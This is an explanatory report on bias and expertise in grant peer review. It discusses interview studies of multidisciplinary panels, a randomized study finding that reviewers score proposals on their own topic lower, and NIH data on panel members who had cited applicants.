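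Sociologists of science, who had mostly studied the natural sciences, usually took originality to mean a new discovery or a new theory. Guetzkow and colleagues sorted 217 descriptions of original work by which part of the research the panelist thought was new. Only 4 per cent concerned original results, perhaps partly because a proposal has no results yet. Nearly a third concerned an original approach, a category that earlier studies had not identified.

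An approach is broader than a theory or a method. It is the way a researcher frames a problem, such as a feminist reading of an author whom critics had never read that way. A panelist who praises a method is thinking of the tools for answering an existing question.

| What is new | Humanities (% of 89 mentions) | History (% of 61) | Social sciences (% of 67) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approach | 33 | 43 | 18 |
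| Data | 21 | 10 | 6 |
| Theory | 18 | 18 | 19 |
| Topic | 15 | 10 | 19 |
| Method | 4 | 8 | 27 |
| Neglected region or period | 6 | 5 | 7 |
| Results | 3 | 7 | 3 |

Social scientists mentioned method most often, and humanists hardly mentioned it. Theory came up about equally often in every discipline. Guetzkow and colleagues report that differences of this size would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times. That calculation treats every mention as independent, but some panelists supplied several. The researchers ran further analyses to allow for this and say the pattern held.

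Reviewers from different disciplines can use the same word to mean different things. Social scientists generally used "data" to mean sets of numbers, historians meant documents in archives, and humanists meant texts, paintings, films or music. Reviewers also described methods in different amounts of detail. A political scientist praised an applicant for comparing regional variation across precincts, while a historian was satisfied that an applicant would read "against the grain of the archives", which the political scientist would hardly consider a method.

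Guetzkow and colleagues offer a tentative explanation, based on a comparison of academic writing in English, history and psychology. Scholars of English tend to begin with a text and build an interpretation from it, so a text that nobody has studied opens up new work. Social scientists tend to begin with a question about a concept and look for a way to answer it, so a better research design advances their work. On this account, each discipline most values the kind of novelty that its own work most needs. That preference is reasonable within the discipline but may be a poor guide to what another discipline needs.

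Social scientists may mention new methods more often partly because the proposals they read contain more of them. Guetzkow and colleagues acknowledge this, and argue that either way the counts reflect what a discipline values. That is reasonable for disciplines as a whole, but it helps less in judging whether an individual reviewer would overlook a new approach in a proposal from another field, because the humanists and social scientists were not given the same proposals to read. The counts also include statements that were not about proposals (about 29 per cent), such as remarks on students, colleagues and the panelists' own research.

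Panelists often treated originality as a sign of good character. They linked it to a moral quality in 99 of the 240 references to it (41 per cent), and 81 per cent of the panelists did so at least once. The rate was similar in all three groups of disciplines. They described people with original proposals as bold, independent or honest, and people with unoriginal ones as lazy, conformist or trendy. A scholar in women's studies supported a proposal partly because she wanted to reward the applicant for taking a risk.

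Merton's universalism holds that a scientist's personal qualities should not affect how their work is judged. Guetzkow and colleagues reply that panelists do not see judgements of character as corrupting the process, because they infer character from the work. But that inference depends on the reviewer knowing what is new in the applicant's field. A social scientist who looks for a new method in a history proposal, and misses the new approach, may conclude that the historian is lazy. Reviewers can misjudge jargon in the same way. One economist liked the topic of a proposal but found its cultural studies vocabulary "extremely uncool" and "very faddish". Some of that vocabulary may have been fashionable padding and some the ordinary language of the applicant's field, and an economist is badly placed to tell which is which.

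Informal criteria such as these are harder to challenge in a meeting than a complaint about sample size. The BMCR reviewer of Lamont's *How Professors Think* (2009) noted that panelists also gave credit for humility, determination, elegance and cultural ease. The reviewer wondered how many of these qualities serve to find "people like us", but thought the question could not be finally resolved. But an applicant trained in a panelist's own school has clearly had years of practice in the vocabulary, manners and kind of daring that the panelist will recognise.

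## Do panels' unwritten rules hold this preference in check?

The gap of 2.5 points between Diallo's village study and Lang's survey appears only if each reviewer judges both proposals by their own standards. The panelists whom Lamont, Mallard and Guetzkow interviewed said they tried not to do this. They described customary rules about whose standards should count for which proposal, and almost all thought their panels had decided fairly. The rules probably restrain reviewers from different disciplines. Within a discipline, they may strengthen the preference, because they leave the decision to a panelist who belongs to one of the schools concerned.

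### The four rules

*Fairness as Appropriateness* calls the central rule cognitive contextualization, which means judging a proposal by the standards of its own field. One anthropologist gave a high rating to a political scientist's very anthropological project. She would have marked an anthropologist down for planning so little fieldwork, but she said it was "an enormous amount" for a political scientist.

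Suppose Diallo is an anthropologist and Lang an economist. A positivist who follows the rule grades Diallo on her intellectual reasons and her attention to complexity, which gives her 8.5. A comprehensive reviewer grades Lang on his intellectual reasons and his test of a general claim, which also gives him 8.5. The panel needs another reason to choose between them, but neither applicant loses because most of the panel shares the other's style.

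The panelists did not think reviewers could agree on general criteria and apply them to every proposal, as earlier writers on fair procedure had expected. A political scientist said that no single standard could cover both statistical work on large data sets and an anthropologist's study of one community.

To follow the rule, a panelist has to know what good work in the other field looks like. The anthropologist could be generous because she knew roughly how much fieldwork political scientists do. Programme officers therefore look for people who can tell a good proposal from a weak one in both cultural studies and political science, and who will not act as gatekeepers for their own discipline.

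Harry Collins, who had observed the British committees with Travis, suggested in a comment on Lamont's book that this knowledge be called interactional expertise, the ability to talk competently about a field without being able to do its research. Lamont (2010), in *Inside the Sausage Factory*, doubted that the term fits. She replied that social scientists and humanists are all writers and researchers, so they judge proposals on skills they have themselves. That seems right for a clear argument or a sensible plan of work, but skill at writing does not enable a historian to judge whether an economist's model is new.

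Under the rule of methodological pluralism, panelists may not treat one method as better than another during meetings. One panelist said he would not ask a political scientist for self-reflexivity, since political scientists "have to have a certain scientism". The rule prevents a panel from rejecting a whole way of working, and panelists resented colleagues who broke it. A geographer was angry with a political scientist who wanted to know how many people were sick, although the applicant proposed to study how people use claims of sickness to mobilise protest. A historian complained that another historian asked every applicant for a hypothesis.

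Pluralism works only if panelists hold back criticism, and some of that criticism may be sound. A positivist political scientist heard a colleague support a proposal because few histories of its subject existed. He doubted that this was a reason to fund it, but he found historical work hard to judge and so, he said, "I tend to shut up on the history ones". The sociologists think such silences help explain why most panelists used only one style. Many kept quiet about proposals far from their own work instead of imposing their style on them.

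Under the rule of deference to expertise, the panelist who knows a topic best has the most say on it. This prevents awards to projects that look original only to outsiders. In *Beyond blind faith*, a historian describes wanting to dispute a colleague's verdicts on Russian proposals, but giving way when the colleague said there were already eleven books on the subject in Russian. Another historian told his panel that he had worked on the period an applicant proposed to study, and he believed she won her fellowship because of his advice.

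Disciplinary sovereignty extends the same deference to a panelist's whole discipline, even on topics outside the panelist's specialty. It protects applicants from reviewers who do not know what the applicants' field takes for granted. One historian had to explain research strategies that any other historian would have found obvious. He was the only historian in the room, so nobody else could have told him if he was making a mistake. His colleagues' trust made him uncomfortable, and he hoped he was "doing this right".

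### When one panelist speaks for a field

All of these rules depend on a panelist who knows the proposal's field, and a small panel that covers many disciplines may have only one for each. Suppose the only anthropologist on a panel of five belongs to school A and adds an own-school bonus of 0.5 points to A's proposals. The other four belong to neither school of anthropology and add no bonus. If all five grades counted equally, her bonus would raise the average for A's proposals by 0.1 points. If the other four defer to her and adopt her grade, the average rises by the full 0.5, as much as if all five came from school A.

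If a specialist is harder on her own school than on its rival, the panel's deference amplifies that harshness just as it would amplify favouritism. In either case, the other panelists are badly placed to correct her. *Beyond blind faith* reports that panelists regard doubts about their expert judgement as a breach of the rules. Members of the British physics committees could allow for a referee's camp because they knew the camps, but a historian who defers on anthropology probably does not know that her colleague belongs to one of two schools.

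Appointing two anthropologists from rival schools would cancel the bonus, but it could hurt anthropology as a whole. In *Peering behind the curtain of peer review*, Berkowitz (2009) reports Lamont's view that internal agreement helps history and economics on multidisciplinary panels, while internal divisions hurt English, anthropology and political science. When a discipline's experts contradict each other, the other panellists have nobody to defer to. A discipline dominated by one school therefore has an advantage over a divided one, even if its proposals are no better.

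### Three conflicts

The sociologists analysed three serious conflicts from the 12 panels. Panelists called them "our bad scene" and "a culture war replayed", among other things.

In one case, a political theorist supported a philosophy proposal that an anthropologist, a historian and a scholar of Romance literature opposed. The literature scholar objected that the applicant treated the topic as a universal phenomenon. The theorist had expected this and argued in his opponents' terms. He stressed the applicant's immersion in the literature and attention to complexity, and asked the others only to apply those standards more loosely to a philosopher.

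His opponents did not accept that he was the expert. One said she always deferred to people who knew a field, but the theorist was "stepping outside of his field and into mine". Another felt that he treated them as amateurs. The theorist was amazed when a colleague remarked that he was ordinarily prejudiced against political theory. The programme officer finally called a vote, which is rare on panels. The proposal apparently lost, since the theorist still believed that the panel had decided wrongly. He sat alone at lunch until the officer came over, heard his case again and told him that the others had made real arguments and were not attacking him or his field. This convinced him that the panel could go on to deliberate fairly.

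The second quarrel was over a geography proposal whose author promised to "measure" a change. An economist looked for a method of measurement and found none. A historian thought that the applicant meant a qualitative assessment, and with seven minutes for the proposal they could not settle what she had meant. Others accused the economist of being a positivist and of imposing his discipline's bias. He replied that he was holding the applicant to her own standards. (*Beyond blind faith* attributes his remarks to a political scientist, perhaps to disguise him.)

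The applicant got her fellowship, though the panel never reached a consensus. The historian believed she would have lost "if I hadn't thrown a fit", and that some panelists gave way because they feared a worse fight. The programme officer later told the panel that it always needed some tough-minded empirical social scientists to defend their standards.

In the third case, a political scientist attacked a proposal as "ideological and not objective". Some other panelists considered political commitment a strength, and a historian defended the proposal. After repeating the same arguments, the panel took a break. The chair asked two panelists who had not read the proposal to read it, and privately asked the two opponents to respect each other's differences. Neither of the new readers liked the proposal, and the historian conceded.

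Panelists in all three disputes agreed that a proposal should be judged by the standards of its own field, but disagreed about which standards those were. The philosophy proposal dealt with subjects that belong to other disciplines. The geographer had used a word that means different things to an economist and a historian. The dispute over ideology was between constructivist and positivist styles, which coexist within some disciplines, so even agreement about the applicant's discipline might not have settled it. If Diallo and Lang were both sociologists, contextualization would give the panel no reason to prefer 8.5 to 6 for either of them, because both styles are accepted in sociology.

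The sociologists treat the anger in these disputes as evidence that the rule exists. They compare the disputes to experiments in which researchers deliberately break a social convention to see how people react. The comparison is fair, and the panelists clearly cared about the rule, but their anger does not show that they followed it the rest of the time. A calm discussion may mean that everyone applied the right standards, or that those who disagreed felt unqualified to speak.

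The way these disputes ended does not inspire much confidence either. The panel got new opinions on the proposal itself only in the dispute over ideology, and those came from people who had probably just watched two colleagues fight over it. A majority rejected the philosophy proposal, although the dispute was about whether they had the right to judge it. If the historian is right, one panelist's temper helped decide the geographer's fellowship.

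Programme officers try to prevent such scenes. They choose panelists with good social skills and start each meeting with the proposals everyone agrees on, so that members trust one another before they reach the difficult, middling ones. One officer described panelists at that stage as ready to "go along with this". This helps a panel finish its work, but it also means that members are most willing to give way on these proposals, where Mitroff and Chubin expected favouritism to matter most.

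### Hard on their own field, fond of their own interests

Most panelists believed that people were hardest on proposals from their own field, which they mostly attributed to knowing the field better. An English professor said he gave high marks to proposals from unfamiliar fields because they sounded exciting, until someone who knew the field pointed out that the work wasn't original.

This could happen without any bias against one's own field. Suppose the expert again gives a strong proposal 7.4 and a weak one 2.6, for an average of 5, but the outsider (w = 0.3) gives unfamiliar work the benefit of the doubt by starting from 6 instead of 5. The outsider's grades for the same proposals become 6.6 and 4.8. They average 5.7, so the expert looks harsh only because the outsider started higher.

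One panel chair made a stronger claim. When critics told him that his panel funded anthropologists from a certain university because so many of them sat on it, he replied that in his experience the opposite happened. The more Middle East specialists a panel had, he said, the fewer Middle East proposals got through, and panelists were so tough on their own discipline that the staff had to find ways to "make them mellow". Specialists' better knowledge alone would not explain this, because it should help them recognise good work in their area and get more of it funded. If the chair is right, something else, such as rivalry or a wish to look impartial, must make specialists harsh. But he gave no figures, and he was defending his panel against a charge of favouritism.

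Panelists have reasons to look impartial. The sociologists report that people who push their own field often lose credibility with the rest of the panel. One historian's least favourite colleague was a woman who said she would sponsor anything on the Middle Ages. The sociologists cannot tell whether panelists' strictness towards their own field is sincere or partly for show, and suspect it is both.

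The interviews also contain a good deal of evidence that panelists liked proposals related to their personal interests. One panelist, an avid follower of dance, named a dance proposal among those he liked a lot. Another supported a proposal on sport and linked her interest to having played elite tennis at school. A third had just come back from watching songbirds when she read a proposal about them. (The sociologists changed some details, such as the bird and the sport, to protect identities.) Two historians came closer to cognitive particularism. One, who compared cultures, favoured proposals that did the same. The other, who studied non-Western societies, gave extra points to projects that looked beyond the West, which is almost exactly an own-school bonus.

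| What the panelist reported | What the reviewer and the proposal share | Effect on the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Musicologist: panelists look especially critically at work from their own field | Discipline | Lower |
| Chair: more Middle East specialists, fewer Middle East awards | Region | Lower |
| Historian: favours cross-cultural comparison, as in his own work | Approach | Higher |
| Historian of non-Western societies: extra points for looking beyond the West | Region and approach | Higher |
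| Dance enthusiast: liked the proposal on dance | Personal interest | Higher |

Some of these reports may conflict, as the two about region seem to, but others are compatible. The comparative historian could be harder on history than on any other discipline and still rank comparative history above other kinds of history. His severity would lower the average for history, and his preference would affect which historians won.

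Only one panelist seems to have checked his own scores. He suspected that he was marking anthropology and history lower than the other social sciences, did some calculations and found a modest bias. He attributed it partly to discipline-specific criteria and told the panel about it at the meeting. This is one person's experience, but it runs against the general belief that reviewers are kind to fields they do not know.

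*Beyond blind faith* reports in a footnote that the kinds of originality panelists praised in proposals tended to overlap with the kinds they saw in their own work. The sociologists call this homophily. It concerns approach as well as topic, and few panelists would think of it as a bias, since each was praising something truly original.

Panels handled personal ties much more strictly. One chair avoided panel members from the Ivy League and other universities that sent in many applications. His panel rejected a student whom the funding agency's president had called his best in 25 years. A historian said his favourite proposal came from a student who quoted him at length. He had supervised some of her independent work, so he stayed out of the discussion. If a stranger had quoted him as much, he would probably have liked the proposal just as well, and no rule would have kept him out of the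 discussion.

### Who can afford to be generous

A historian who worked on America said he was sometimes harder on proposals in American history because he did not want to defer to his own field every time. History always did well, he said, so strictness was "a luxury I can afford". Other panelists described two philosophers as very eager for their own discipline to win awards. According to a programme officer, philosophy proposals receive few awards.

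Suppose a competition awards 30 fellowships a year, of which history usually wins ten and philosophy one. If a historian judges his own discipline strictly and it loses one award, history still has nine, and he has gained a reputation for fairness that will help him in later arguments. A philosopher who is equally strict could leave his discipline with none, so he risks far more by showing fairness, even if he cares about it just as much. Historians can also assume that their discipline will win some awards, so they tend to worry about which periods and regions the awards cover.

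The historians' strictness is thus a poor guide to how members of a small discipline or a minority school would behave. But the evidence about the philosophers is thin, because there were only two and the description comes from colleagues who were competing with them for the same money. The philosophers may also have been right, since if the rest of the panel could not see what was good in a philosophy proposal, a philosopher who argued hard for it would have been correcting a bias.

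### Does believing in fairness make it so?

The panelists' confidence does not show that their panels were fair. Many of the rules prevent open disagreement, and people who seldom hear objections tend to see the outcome as uncontroversial, whatever its merits. The sociologists did not interview rejected applicants. They observed some of the meetings but left those observations out of *Beyond blind faith* because they did not have access to all the deliberations.

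Printculture, an academic blog, complained that Lamont's book keeps too close to the participants' own view of themselves. The reviewer said most academics have seen committee members vote without having read the files, go along with whoever shouts loudest, or see it as a duty to stop a school of thought they hate from spreading. People are unlikely to confess to any of this in an interview. Gasman, in *The “Truthiness” of Academic Meritocracy*, noted that panelists felt impartial but did not seem to see how their own status, race, gender or class might influence them. She was also struck by the deals panelists made, some of them because a member had a plane to catch, and by how the quality of discussion fell as people grew tired.

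Lamont replied to some of her other critics that she was "not so naïve" as to believe everything evaluators told her. She treats their accounts as social facts that need explaining. She takes no position on whether peer review as a whole is fair, though she thinks one can judge particular decisions. But she claims that the panelists' beliefs, and what they do to make the system work, make peer review fairer. Berkowitz suggests how this might happen. Panelists know that colleagues are judging their performance, and they hope to leave the meeting with a better reputation, so they read carefully and prepare arguments instead of following their instincts.

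This is plausible as an account of effort, since a panelist who believes in the process is less likely to skip the reading or trade votes. It is less convincing for cognitive particularism, because a careful reader can prefer her own school's work without noticing, and careful reading may only give her better arguments for it. De Gruyter Brill, which sells the book, quotes an endorsement by Craig Calhoun of the Social Science Research Council, one of the funders in the study, who summarises Lamont as arguing that reviewers favour work like their own much more than they realise. If so, their sincerity does little to prevent this preference.

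Lamont's other defence is that taste and emotion belong in the process. She told Berkowitz that earlier studies of peer review had treated emotion as irrelevant or corrupting, whereas she considers it "essential to evaluation". Panelists talk about what excites them, and nobody can define an interesting question without reference to someone's interests. The sociologists add that panelists tolerate taste but not self-interest. The dance enthusiast was judging work outside his own discipline and would gain nothing if it won, so his colleagues had no reason to suspect him of self-interest.

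She is right that no panel could choose among problems without taste. But the distinction between taste and interest concerns the reviewer's motives, and makes no difference to an applicant who loses to the dance proposal. An anthropologist on one of the panels said that excellence is in some ways "what looks most like you". She thought this acceptable if the panel was balanced in discipline, expertise, background and the kind of school its members came from. The panel tilt is zero under that condition, but only if every member's taste counts. When four members defer to the fifth, a balanced panel's decision can still reflect one person's taste. Lamont herself hopes that evaluators who reflect on their work will move towards a system in which patronage and idiosyncratic taste carry less weight.

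The sociologists do not extend their findings to single-discipline panels, but suggest two ways in which those might differ. Members might defer to whoever knows the subfield, just as members of multidisciplinary panels defer to each other's disciplines. Or, since they all know the standards and the evidence, they might argue openly and trust the result because the proposals had survived criticism. The physics committees that Travis and Collins watched seem closer to the second.

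## Do reviewers score proposals on their own topic higher or lower?

The panel chair who said that Middle East specialists sank Middle East proposals had no data on this. In two later studies of individual reviewers, the people who knew a topic best gave the lowest scores, which supports his claim. But an economist who examined tens of thousands of decisions by NIH panels found a small advantage for applicants whose work the panel's members had cited. Both findings can be right, since they concern different kinds of closeness and different stages of the decision.

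### A competition with randomly assigned reviewers

Funders normally choose reviewers who suit a proposal. If a reviewer who works on a similar topic then gives it a high score, nobody can tell whether the proposal was good or the reviewer was biased. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, avoided this problem by assigning reviewers at random. They worked with the administrators of a real grant competition for research on hormone system diseases at an American medical school.

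The competition asked for ideas and hypotheses, not full research plans. Each proposal had a single author and was about six pages long. The best 12 won $2,500 each and a better chance in a second round worth $1 million. The organisers received 150 proposals, 72 of them from the host university.

The researchers invited 180 of the school's most published staff to review, in three groups of 60 chosen to vary in how closely their work related to the subject. The first group had published on the disease, the second had not but had co-written papers with someone who had, and the third had neither connection. The 142 who accepted had published an average of 101 papers each, about ten times as many as the applicants.

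Each reviewer received one of ten random batches of 15 proposals, which produced 2,130 reviewer-proposal pairs and about 14 scores for each proposal. The proposals carried no names, and the reviewers worked alone without knowing who the others were. They scored each proposal from 1 to 10 for its likely impact on "disease care, patients, or research".

The average score was 5.7, with a standard deviation of 2.6. Differences between proposals explained 26 per cent of the variation in scores, and differences between reviewers explained 19 per cent. The rest, more than half, came from chance and the match between reviewer and proposal.

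### How far is a proposal from its reviewer?

The researchers measured intellectual distance with Medical Subject Headings, the standard keywords that the US National Library of Medicine uses to index articles. The 2012 list had 26,579 terms, covering methods as well as subjects. A trained librarian gave each proposal about 12 of them. The researchers counted how many of each reviewer's papers carried each term. They then calculated the cosine of the angle between the reviewer's terms and the proposal's, which is 1 when the reviewer's papers have the same mix of terms as the proposal and 0 when they have none in common.

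Suppose a proposal has the terms insulin, obesity and mice, each counted once. One reviewer has eight papers on insulin, four on obesity and eight on mice. Multiplying the counts for each term and adding the results gives 8 + 4 + 8 = 20, and dividing by the two vector lengths (√3 for the proposal and 12 for the reviewer) gives 0.96. Another reviewer has six papers on mice and eight on bone density. Mice is the only shared term, so the result is 6 ÷ (√3 × 10) = 0.35. The researchers calculated this for all the pairs and ranked them from closest to most distant.

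This measures shared topic reasonably well but shared school of thought poorly, as with the neuroscientists who study the same circuit. The second reviewer's 0.35 comes entirely from her using the same animal.

### Closer reviewers gave lower scores

Boudreau and colleagues found that reviewers who knew the subject were stricter, whichever way they made the comparison.

| Comparison | Difference in score (out of 10) | Standard error |
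|---|---|---|
| Reviewers who had not published on the disease, against those who had | +0.37 | 0.12 |
| Most distant pair against closest, for the same proposal | +1.10 | 0.19 |
| The same, also allowing for each reviewer's general severity | +0.86 | 0.33 |
| Most novel proposal against least novel | −2.67 | 0.64 |

Specialists might simply be harsher people, so in the third and most demanding comparison the researchers checked how each reviewer's scores varied between nearer and more distant proposals. The gap was still close to a point. The margin of error is wide, from about 0.2 to 1.5 points, but it excludes the kind of favour towards one's own topic that Travis and Collins's argument might suggest. Having a co-author who worked on the disease made no difference.

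Scores rose steadily with the distance between a proposal and the reviewer's own work, and the very closest reviewers did not react in any special way. When the researchers let this effect vary between reviewers, it averaged 1.48 points with a standard deviation of 0.61. If the effect is normally distributed, about 99 in 100 reviewers would mark down work near their own.

The whole-point difference is between the closest and most distant reviewers, and few funders would choose between those extremes. The closest reviewer for each proposal was, on average, at the 13th percentile of distance, and the average across all reviewers was the 50th. Using only the closest reviewer for each proposal would therefore lower scores by about 0.3 points (0.37 × 0.86). This matters little if every proposal gets an equally close reviewer, but more if some get a specialist and others get a more distant reviewer,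 who would tend to score higher.

The researchers also ranked the 150 proposals by the closest reviewer's score alone. The average proposal moved 32 places from its position in the group's ranking, compared with about 50 for two random rankings, so the specialists and the group agreed to some extent. Some of the movement must be noise, because one score is less reliable than the average of 14. But when the researchers removed part of that noise, the two rankings moved further apart among the best proposals. They take this as a sign that specialists notice differences between those proposals that others miss.

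### The penalty for novelty

The researchers measured a proposal's novelty as the share of its keyword pairs that had never appeared together in PubMed, a database of about 21 million articles in life science and medicine. A proposal with 12 keywords has 66 pairs, so if six of those are new, its share is 9 per cent. The researchers then ranked the proposals by this share.

More novel proposals got lower scores, and the most novel fifth accounted for most of the effect. Among the more conventional proposals, a little extra novelty raised the score. The researchers suggest that experts understand new work through models built for old work, and so misjudge the proposals that differ most from it.

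The novelty penalty is much less secure than the result about distance. Nobody can assign novelty at random, so Boudreau and colleagues had to adjust for the applicant's publications and citations, the proposal's length and layout, and its keywords. They had the necessary data for only 689 reviewer-proposal pairs, or about 50 proposals at 14 reviewers each, which is very few for so many adjustments. Without adjustments, the penalty was 0.25 points with a standard error of 0.20, so it could easily be chance. The researchers are reassured that adding adjustments generally made the penalty larger, but they accept that very novel proposals may actually be worse on average.

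If reviewers do penalise unfamiliar work, they favour familiar work in general rather than work like their own. Reviewers close to a proposal's topic and those far from it seemed to penalise such work equally. Hiding applicants' names would not remove the penalty. Averaging more scores would not remove it either, because all the reviewers would share it.

### Sharper eyes or rivalry

Reviewers may mark down work near their own because they see more of its faults, or because they want to hold back a competitor. Boudreau and colleagues prefer the first explanation. They suggest that a proposal's merits are often plain to anyone, but that finding its faults takes expertise.

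Any ecologist can see that the stranger whose proposal Hale is reviewing would collect a valuable ten-year record of a forest. Hale also knows that the plots flood, that the soil sensors fail in the third year and that the control area is too small. If every reviewer starts at 8 and takes off a point for each fault they notice, Hale gives the proposal 5, and an outsider who notices only the small control area gives it 7. Neither reviewer is biased against the proposal, but Hale's score is better because it reflects all three faults.

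The researchers could not show that the specialists' low scores were better in this sense, because they had no measure of the proposals' quality. A specialist might also take off a point because they would have chosen a different sensor, and we can't tell this apart from a real fault using the scores alone. Some of the strictness could therefore come from specialists preferring their own methods.

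Their evidence against rivalry is mixed. They reasoned that a proposal that is both close and novel should threaten a reviewer most, and they found no extra penalty for that combination. They also found no difference between senior and junior reviewers, or between men and women. But the standard error on the penalty estimate was more than a point, so they could have missed a considerable reaction to rivals. The setting is a stronger argument, because these were very successful scientists reading six-page proposals by anonymous and mostly junior colleagues, whom they had little reason to fear.

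They also doubt that distant reviewers simply guess. Guessing would make the distant scores more scattered without changing their average, but the average changed and the scatter did not. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because some people who know little will guess wildly and others will choose a safe 5 or 6, and the two habits could cancel out, leaving the scatter unchanged.

In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, Gallo, Sullivan and Glisson (2016) analysed 1,450 evaluations of 725 biomedical applications from ordinary reviewing. The 1,044 reviewers knew who the applicants were and rated their own expertise. Again, those who claimed more expertise tended to be harsher, and the relationship was roughly linear. It could vary with the seniority of the reviewer and the applicant, which the researchers thought might reflect social networks.

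This makes it unlikely that hidden names or an unusual competition caused the harshness at the medical school. But the reviewers in this study read fewer than two applications each on average, so the researchers could rarely compare the same reviewer's scores for work close to their own topic and work far from it. People who call themselves experts may also mark more severely whatever the topic.

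### What the NIH's decisions show

Some reviewers prefer their own topic. One NIH reviewer, a neurotoxicology specialist, described the reaction in a guide for applicants: "if you're not doing neurotoxicology, you're not doing interesting science". The economist Danielle Li quotes this in *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (2013), a draft of her research on NIH panels. The published article, *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2017), concludes that reviewers are both better informed and more biased about projects in their own area.

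Li separates knowledge from favour by comparing strong and weak applications. Knowledge should help strong applications and hurt weak ones, while favour should help both. In the example from the start of the report, the expert's score (w = 0.8) minus the outsider's (w = 0.3) is 0.5(q − 5) + b, where q is the proposal's quality and b is the bonus for resemblance.

| Quality of proposal | Outsider's score | Expert's difference, no bonus | Expert's difference, bonus of 1.5 | Expert's difference, bonus of −0.5 |
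|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5.9 | +1.5 | +3.0 | +1.0 |
| 5 | 5.0 | 0 | +1.5 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 4.1 | −1.5 | 0 | −2.0 |

Without a bonus, expert readers lower the scores of weak proposals as much as they raise the scores of strong ones. A positive bonus raises every number in the column, so weak proposals lose less or nothing.

To apply this, Li needed a measure of quality for rejected applications as well as funded ones. Applicants for the NIH's main project grant have often nearly finished the work they describe, and publish it even if they are rejected. So Li counted citations to articles that the applicant published within a year of the panel meeting and that shared at least four meaningful words with the application's title. The grant itself could hardly have affected articles published so soon.

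The matching of articles to grants is conservative and misses many articles. In 1999, for example, the NIH funded John Boothroyd of Stanford to study how the parasite *Toxoplasma* enters and leaves cells. Li lists five of his articles from the following year. Three of them acknowledge the grant, but her method links only one to it.

She counted a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. But scientists tend to cite good work. The matched articles earned about 6 citations on average when no panel member had cited the applicant, and 10 or 11 when one member had. In a simple comparison of the two groups, the higher quality of the cited applicants' work would therefore look like favouritism.

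Li therefore compared applicants in the same meeting who had been cited by the same number of panel members. NIH panels had 15 to 30 permanent members, who served for four years, and 10 to 20 temporary ones. The two kinds had similar scientific records, but the permanent members had more influence. If a permanent member has cited one applicant and a temporary member another, the two applicants should be about equally good, but the first has a more influential reviewer close to their work. This comparison measures only how much more a permanent member's closeness helps than a temporary member's, so it probably understates the total effect of closeness.

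Across 93,558 applications, each additional permanent panel member who had cited the applicant raised the chance of a score good enough for funding by about 0.5 percentage points. The gain rose with the quality of the application, from 0.4 points for applications with no matched citations to 1.3 points for those with some and 2.1 points for those that led to articles among the most cited in their field. About 28 per cent of applications in the last group scored well enough for funding.

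That is roughly what the column with a bonus of 1.5 looks like. Strong applications gained most, so the reviewers knew something. Applications with no sign of quality also gained a little, though better knowledge alone should have lowered their chances. But the evidence that reviewers knew more is stronger than the evidence that they favoured work like their own. About 86 per cent of applications had no matched citations, and Boothroyd's articles suggest that some of these were good. If panel members recognised good work that the method missed, their knowledge explains part of the 0.4-point gain too. That gain is also only about two standard errors from zero. Among new projects, as opposed to renewals, close reviewers seemed to reduce the chances of the weakest quarter by 0.8 points, though this could be random variation.

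Li counts as bias any preference that does not match later citations, whatever the reviewer's reason. The American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017), a summary of her article, mentions reviewers who want more money for their own area of science and reviewers who are simply drawn to it. Citations are not a neutral measure, because a large school has more people to cite its members' work. A panel that favours such a school may therefore appear to have good judgement.

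Li finds that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the costs of bias. According to the American Economic Association, she estimates that excluding closely linked reviewers would reduce the average quality of funded projects by about 3 per cent. Her comparison covers only submitted applications. In an interview for Kellogg Insight's *When the Experts Are Biased* (2013), Li said that researchers who expect a panel to be biased against their field may put less effort into their research and applications.

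Her 2013 draft also offers a theory of why a panel might listen to a reviewer it knows is biased, because the reviewer's knowledge of the topic can outweigh a moderate bias. Suppose the panel wants to fund applications with a quality above 7, and the reviewer's bias adds 0.5 to those on their own topic, so they recommend any above 6.5. If the recommended applications average more than 7, the panel does better by following the advice than by funding nothing on the topic. If the bias is large enough, the average falls below 7 and the panel ignores the reviewer, so even excellent applications on that topic fail. The British physics committees seem to have made a similar calculation when they asked which camp a referee came from.

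### Likeness between an applicant and a whole panel

Researchers can also compare the applicant with the panel as a group, rather than tracing citations by individual members. *Similar-to-me effects in the grant application process* (2023) distinguishes panels that lean towards applied research from those that lean towards basic research. Applicants whose work was more applied had a lower chance of success with basic panels, but not with applied ones. This is some evidence that panels favour work like their own, although only the basic panels marked down the other kind.

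The same study distinguishes panels by their members' research performance. An increase of one standard deviation in an applicant's research performance raised the probability of success by 9.4 per cent with a top panel and by only 2.1 per cent with other panels. Productive researchers may prefer people like themselves, or they may be better at recognising good work. As with the NIH, we can't tell which without knowing the quality of the proposals.

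A panel's average can also hide how far its members are from an applicant. Suppose researchers are rated from 0 (entirely basic) to 10 (entirely applied). A panel of five people rated 5 and a panel rated 0, 0, 5, 10 and 10 both average 5. An applicant rated 5 matches both averages, but is at a distance of 0 from every member of the first panel and an average distance of 4 from members of the second. Wang and Sandström point out that a committee of six or seven cannot include every tradition in a field. Most applicants to such a committee will therefore be close to one or two members at best, and the result may depend on whether those members introduce the proposal.

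### Why the results point in opposite directions

Part of the explanation is that reviewers share keywords with everyone who works on their topic, but mostly cite people whose work they find useful. Suppose a reviewer has ten applicants on her own topic. She relies on and cites the work of four of them, and would give their proposals 7. She thinks little of the other six, never cites them and would give their proposals 4.5. Her average for the topic is 5.5. If she gives proposals on distant topics 6, a study based on keywords will find that she scores her own topic half a point lower, while a study based on citations will find that she scores close applicants a full point higher.

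Li's comparison of permanent with temporary members removes differences in the applicants' quality, but it does not change this. The applicant whom a permanent member has cited still has the more influential admirer. (Boudreau and colleagues describe her measure the other way round, as applicants citing panel members, which would suggest a different explanation, such as flattery.)

The studies also measure different outcomes. A strict expert can lower the average score for a topic and still help it win grants. With the bonus of −0.5 in the table above, the expert's average is half a point lower than the outsider's, but if the cut-off is 6.5, only the expert's score for the strong proposal (6.9) is high enough for funding. The difference in outcomes cannot be the whole explanation, because Li found that the panel's final score also rose slightly when a permanent member had cited the applicant,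 although that rise was barely distinguishable from chance.

NIH members also meet. A member who knows the applicant's work can argue for it, and the others may defer, as panelists told Lamont and her colleagues they did. The medical school's reviewers never spoke to each other, so a specialist's enthusiasm could affect only one of the 14 scores.

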